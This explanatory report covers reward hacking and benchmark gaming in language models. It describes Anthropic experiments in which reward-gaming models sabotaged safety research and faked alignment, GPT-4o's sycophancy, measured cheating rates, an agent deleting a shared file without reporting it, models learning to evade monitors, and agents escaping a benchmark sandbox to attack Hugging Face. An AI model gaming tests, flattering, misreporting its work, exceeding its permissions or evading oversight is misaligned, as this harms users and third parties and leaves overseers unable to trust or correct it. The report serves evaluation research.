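Experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggest that a language model that learns to game its training tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks that it could game. The model learned to game them, as the researchers expected, but it also began to deceive and to sabotage work in ways that the training had never rewarded.

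The blog post *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes a passage from Anthropic's summary that describes a model sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and pretending to share its developers' aims. One possible explanation is that gaming a test resembles other kinds of dishonesty in the text the model first learned from, so strengthening one may strengthen the rest.

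The remedy Anthropic reported supports this explanation. When the researchers told the model during training that gaming the reward was acceptable or even desirable, learning to game it led to much less misbehaviour of other kinds. Strict warnings against gaming had the opposite effect, presumably because a model that games the task anyway is then learning to break rules. Giving permission is a loosening, since conduct that used to count as cheating no longer does. It limits other misbehaviour, but a model trained this way may still game its tasks.

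The hints make it harder to say how often this would happen without them. In separate preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking by Claude without demonstrating it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The models later gamed rewards more or less often, depending on what the documents said. The hints in the programming experiment may therefore have influenced how the model behaved, as well as speeding up its discovery of the tricks.

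Anthropic returned to the subject in 2026 with a post called *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which is cited in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether training encourages models to invent sources. The title indicates that researchers set out to make the model misaligned. Such a model is useful for testing whether safeguards would catch one that sought reward for its own sake, but not for measuring how often ordinary training produces one. There is also reason for caution about safeguards that have passed only tests of this kind, because a detection method that worked on planted flaws failed in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

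## Observation of AI systems and benchmarks in use

People who observe a commercial model in use cannot retrain it with a different reward, and they usually know only what the company discloses about its training. OpenAI gave an unusually full account of one failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, caused the model to flatter users.

### The GPT-4o update

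OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains model updates on a mix of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

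Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and that two changes each raise the flattering answer's relative score by 0.6. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.4, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, so training makes flattering answers more common.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. As well as praising users, the model confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it supplied lines praising hunger. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version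 on Monday.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what pleases them. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. The trial therefore could not work as an audit measure for sycophancy, because the model had been trained to earn the kind of approval the trial measured.

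Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, though none had named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' concerns were vague and came from a few people, while the users' ratings were positive and easy to count, but the testers' opinions were the more independent check because they had not been part of the reward.

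OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its longer account, published three days later, attributes the problem to several changes and describes this as an early assessment. To measure how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it, and the longer account reports no such comparison.

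Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and be prepared to stop a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. These changes were a repair, and they made it harder for OpenAI to launch models. The company did not say it would stop training on users' ratings. Because a sycophancy test can now stop a launch, developers have a reason to train models to do well on that particular test.

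### Measured rates of reward hacking

Flattery raises a model's ratings in conversation, and models that work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, can also raise their scores by cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described increasingly clear cases of this in tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The models seemed to know that their users would not want them to cheat, and disavowed cheating when asked.

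Several organisations now measure how often models cheat. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker whose reward hacking test covers 20 models. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others reported by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

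| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 simulated environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

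There are only 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one and never in the others would have a rate of 4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1 per cent could come from a single weakness or from occasional lapses in many scenarios. The margin of error puts its rate between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The gap between them and the models at the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

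Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether every case should count. For instance, the agent that deleted the file may have been careless about other people's work without trying to fool any scorer. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

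Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people or language models usually judge whether a run involved cheating, and that both can be unreliable. He instead builds a loophole into each task so that a program can tell whether the agent used it. This makes the verdict reliable, but only for loopholes the designer planted.

Language-model judges may be good enough at detecting obvious cheating. Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and compared a language-model judge with human review. The judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. Running the programs on extra tests that the agents had not seen, an ordinary audit measure, improved detection only slightly. Borderline cases remain difficult, and strict and lenient judges could produce quite different cheating rates for the same runs.

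Cheating rates differ widely between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. xAI's Grok had the highest rate, at 78 per cent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, at 11 per cent. If CheatBench included any of OpenAI's models, their rates must have been at least 11 per cent, although OpenAI's models have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. All five models, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes broke the rules, and GPT-5.4 had a rate of 14.1 per cent.

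A rate describes a model on a particular set of tasks, so a developer could truthfully advertise the lowest of several rates, much as an Australian official could choose between total and average citations.

Reports from ordinary use are even harder to turn into a rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that people described in public posts. A language model labelled 217 of them (6 per cent) as reward hacking and 328 as sycophancy. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many tasks went well or how much cheating went unnoticed. The collection shows what kinds of trouble people notice and post about, but it can't be used to estimate the share of tasks that involve cheating.

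### What a low rate can mean

Some developers' newer models cheated much less often in Gray Swan's test than their older ones. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, compared with 14.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes from recent evidence that models increasingly cheat on tests. Both findings can be true, since a model that often succeeds honestly on moderately difficult tasks may still cheat on harder ones. Gray Swan's tracker had also only just opened, so its figures provide little evidence about the long-term trend.

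A developer might lower the rate by training its models to respect what users want. It might also train on scenarios that happen to resemble the test, which would lower the rate on the test but perhaps nowhere else. Developers keep most details of their training private, so outsiders cannot tell from the published rates which they did. The same problem arose with Chicago's test scores, but Jacob could at least examine pupils' answers to individual questions.

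A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. When Singapore and South Korea jointly tested how agents handle private data, Singapore AISI (2026) reported signs in some runs that the agents had taken into account that they were in a simulation. It also found gaps in how automated judges interpreted the runs. Both findings are reasons to check the low rates in other tests, though neither shows that those rates are false.

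Training can make the problem worse if it punishes only the cheating that a monitor catches. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs and the monitor catches 15 of them. If training removes only those 15, the measured rate falls to zero while the real rate is still about 5 per cent. If the model instead learns to hide all 20, the measured rate also falls to zero, but the real rate stays at 20 per cent. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models might learn to evade monitors this way, and that until recently the concern had been mainly theoretical.

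Cheating on a test can also do damage outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped its closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal, the agents had been exchanging messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. This is a single incident in an unusual setting, where the agents' task was to break into systems, but it shows that developers cannot assume a model's efforts to raise its score will stay within the test.

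### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested in the same way. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs, according to figures in R&D World:

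| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 per cent and its horizon is under 20 hours. If METR leaves out the runs with cheating, the model succeeds on four of six tasks, or 67 per cent, and its horizon is over 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent and the horizon is longer still.

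METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is suitable for measuring how much useful work the model will do, since a user gets nothing from a task that only appears to be finished. But it may understate what the model could do if it had no way to cheat, because it might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on. Leaving out the runs with cheating gives an accurate estimate only if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheated mostly on the tasks that were hardest for it.

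Discarding these runs also removed much of the evidence, since they included some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The margin of error on the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and the highest was far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results.

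NIST (2025), the American standards institute, makes a stronger case against counting cheating as success. It argues that when a model uses a loophole, deliberately or not, the test may no longer measure what its designers think it does. Comparisons also become unfair, because a model that follows the designers' intentions loses to one that does not, and developers fall in the rankings for training their models not to cheat.

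METR published all three figures, which let readers see how much of the result came from the definition. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, and evidently approved it even though it was not flattering. Readers still cannot know what such a condition has kept out of other reports.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Benchmark scores help sell models and attract investors, so the developer is also an agent whose target is the benchmark. It can raise the score by choosing carefully what to submit.

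*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena hides models' names from visitors and uses the visitors' votes to give each model a score. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions and keeping the best raised the top score by about 100 points. The researchers also tested their own private versions on the real site and found that even a few could produce a large gain, including when the models were identical or nearly so.

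Testing several versions of a model and keeping the one with the highest score is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers. If the versions are identical, the winner's lead is due only to luck. For example, if ten copies of a model each have a true score of 1,300, and chance moves each measured score by about 10 points, the best of the ten will typically score about 1,315. If the versions differ, some of the winner's lead reflects a real preference among voters.

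The site's operators disputed the study. They argued that its simulation was flawed, that any developer could submit more models, and that they published a score only for the version a developer released. The last point has some merit, because a company that tries ten designs and sells the best one has improved its product. But developers with more money can build more versions, which gives them a better chance of a high score even under the same rules. Earlier that month, Meta had reached second place with a conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released to the public. The operators then tightened their rules, to Meta's disadvantage.

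Collecting new votes after a model's release would remove the part of its lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from tuning it to voters' tastes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models may become fitted to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site, and Wen and colleagues found that training a model on the site's votes made people accept more of its wrong answers. A developer that picks the most popular of ten versions is also selecting for voters' tastes, though less strongly than by training on votes.

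### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

A benchmark with definite right answers is less affected by voters' tastes. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from a software project and runs tests on the model's fix. Some of the original tasks were impossible, so OpenAI published a checked subset in August 2024. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes this subset as 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects.

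Removing impossible tasks from a benchmark raises every score. If 20 of 100 tasks are impossible and a model solves 40, dropping the impossible ones raises its rate from 40 to 50 per cent. The change was a repair, though it looks like a loosening from the figures alone. Failing an impossible task gives no information about a model's skill, and no developer gained much over the others.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark became a standard figure in announcements of new models. OpenAI also used such measures to track risks under its own safety framework. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures.

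OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, which made up about 27.6 per cent of the benchmark. According to the Chinese version of its article, at least 59.4 per cent of these tasks had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Those tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every independent solution, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84 per cent, and the best models were already close to that limit.

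OpenAI also found that models had seen some problems and their solutions in training. The tasks and their repairs come from public projects, so this can happen without anyone intending to cheat. It also makes the faulty tests more harmful, because a model that remembers the original repair may pass a test that rejects every other correct one. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect memory more than skill. The audit looked only at tasks that models often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient.

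In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The company had a possible interest in the change, since a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, held the top score of 80.9 per cent. But the evidence indicates that the change was a repair. OpenAI had described specific faults that others could check, the new test was harder for its own models too, and Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, now also labels the old one "Flawed".

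OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. By July 2026 the company had also audited this benchmark, using models' attempts and the records of their failures to flag tasks that were probably faulty. This second audit of a coding benchmark came within five months of the first, whereas the Department of Labor revised its job-training measures over about 20 years.

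Much of the rise on SWE-bench Pro may be real, because coding models improved quickly in those months. The benchmark also draws on private code, which is less likely to have been in the training data. If models score much higher on the public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, memorization probably accounts for some of the gain. Developers who have kept their old models can also run them on a new or corrected benchmark to measure progress on a single scale.
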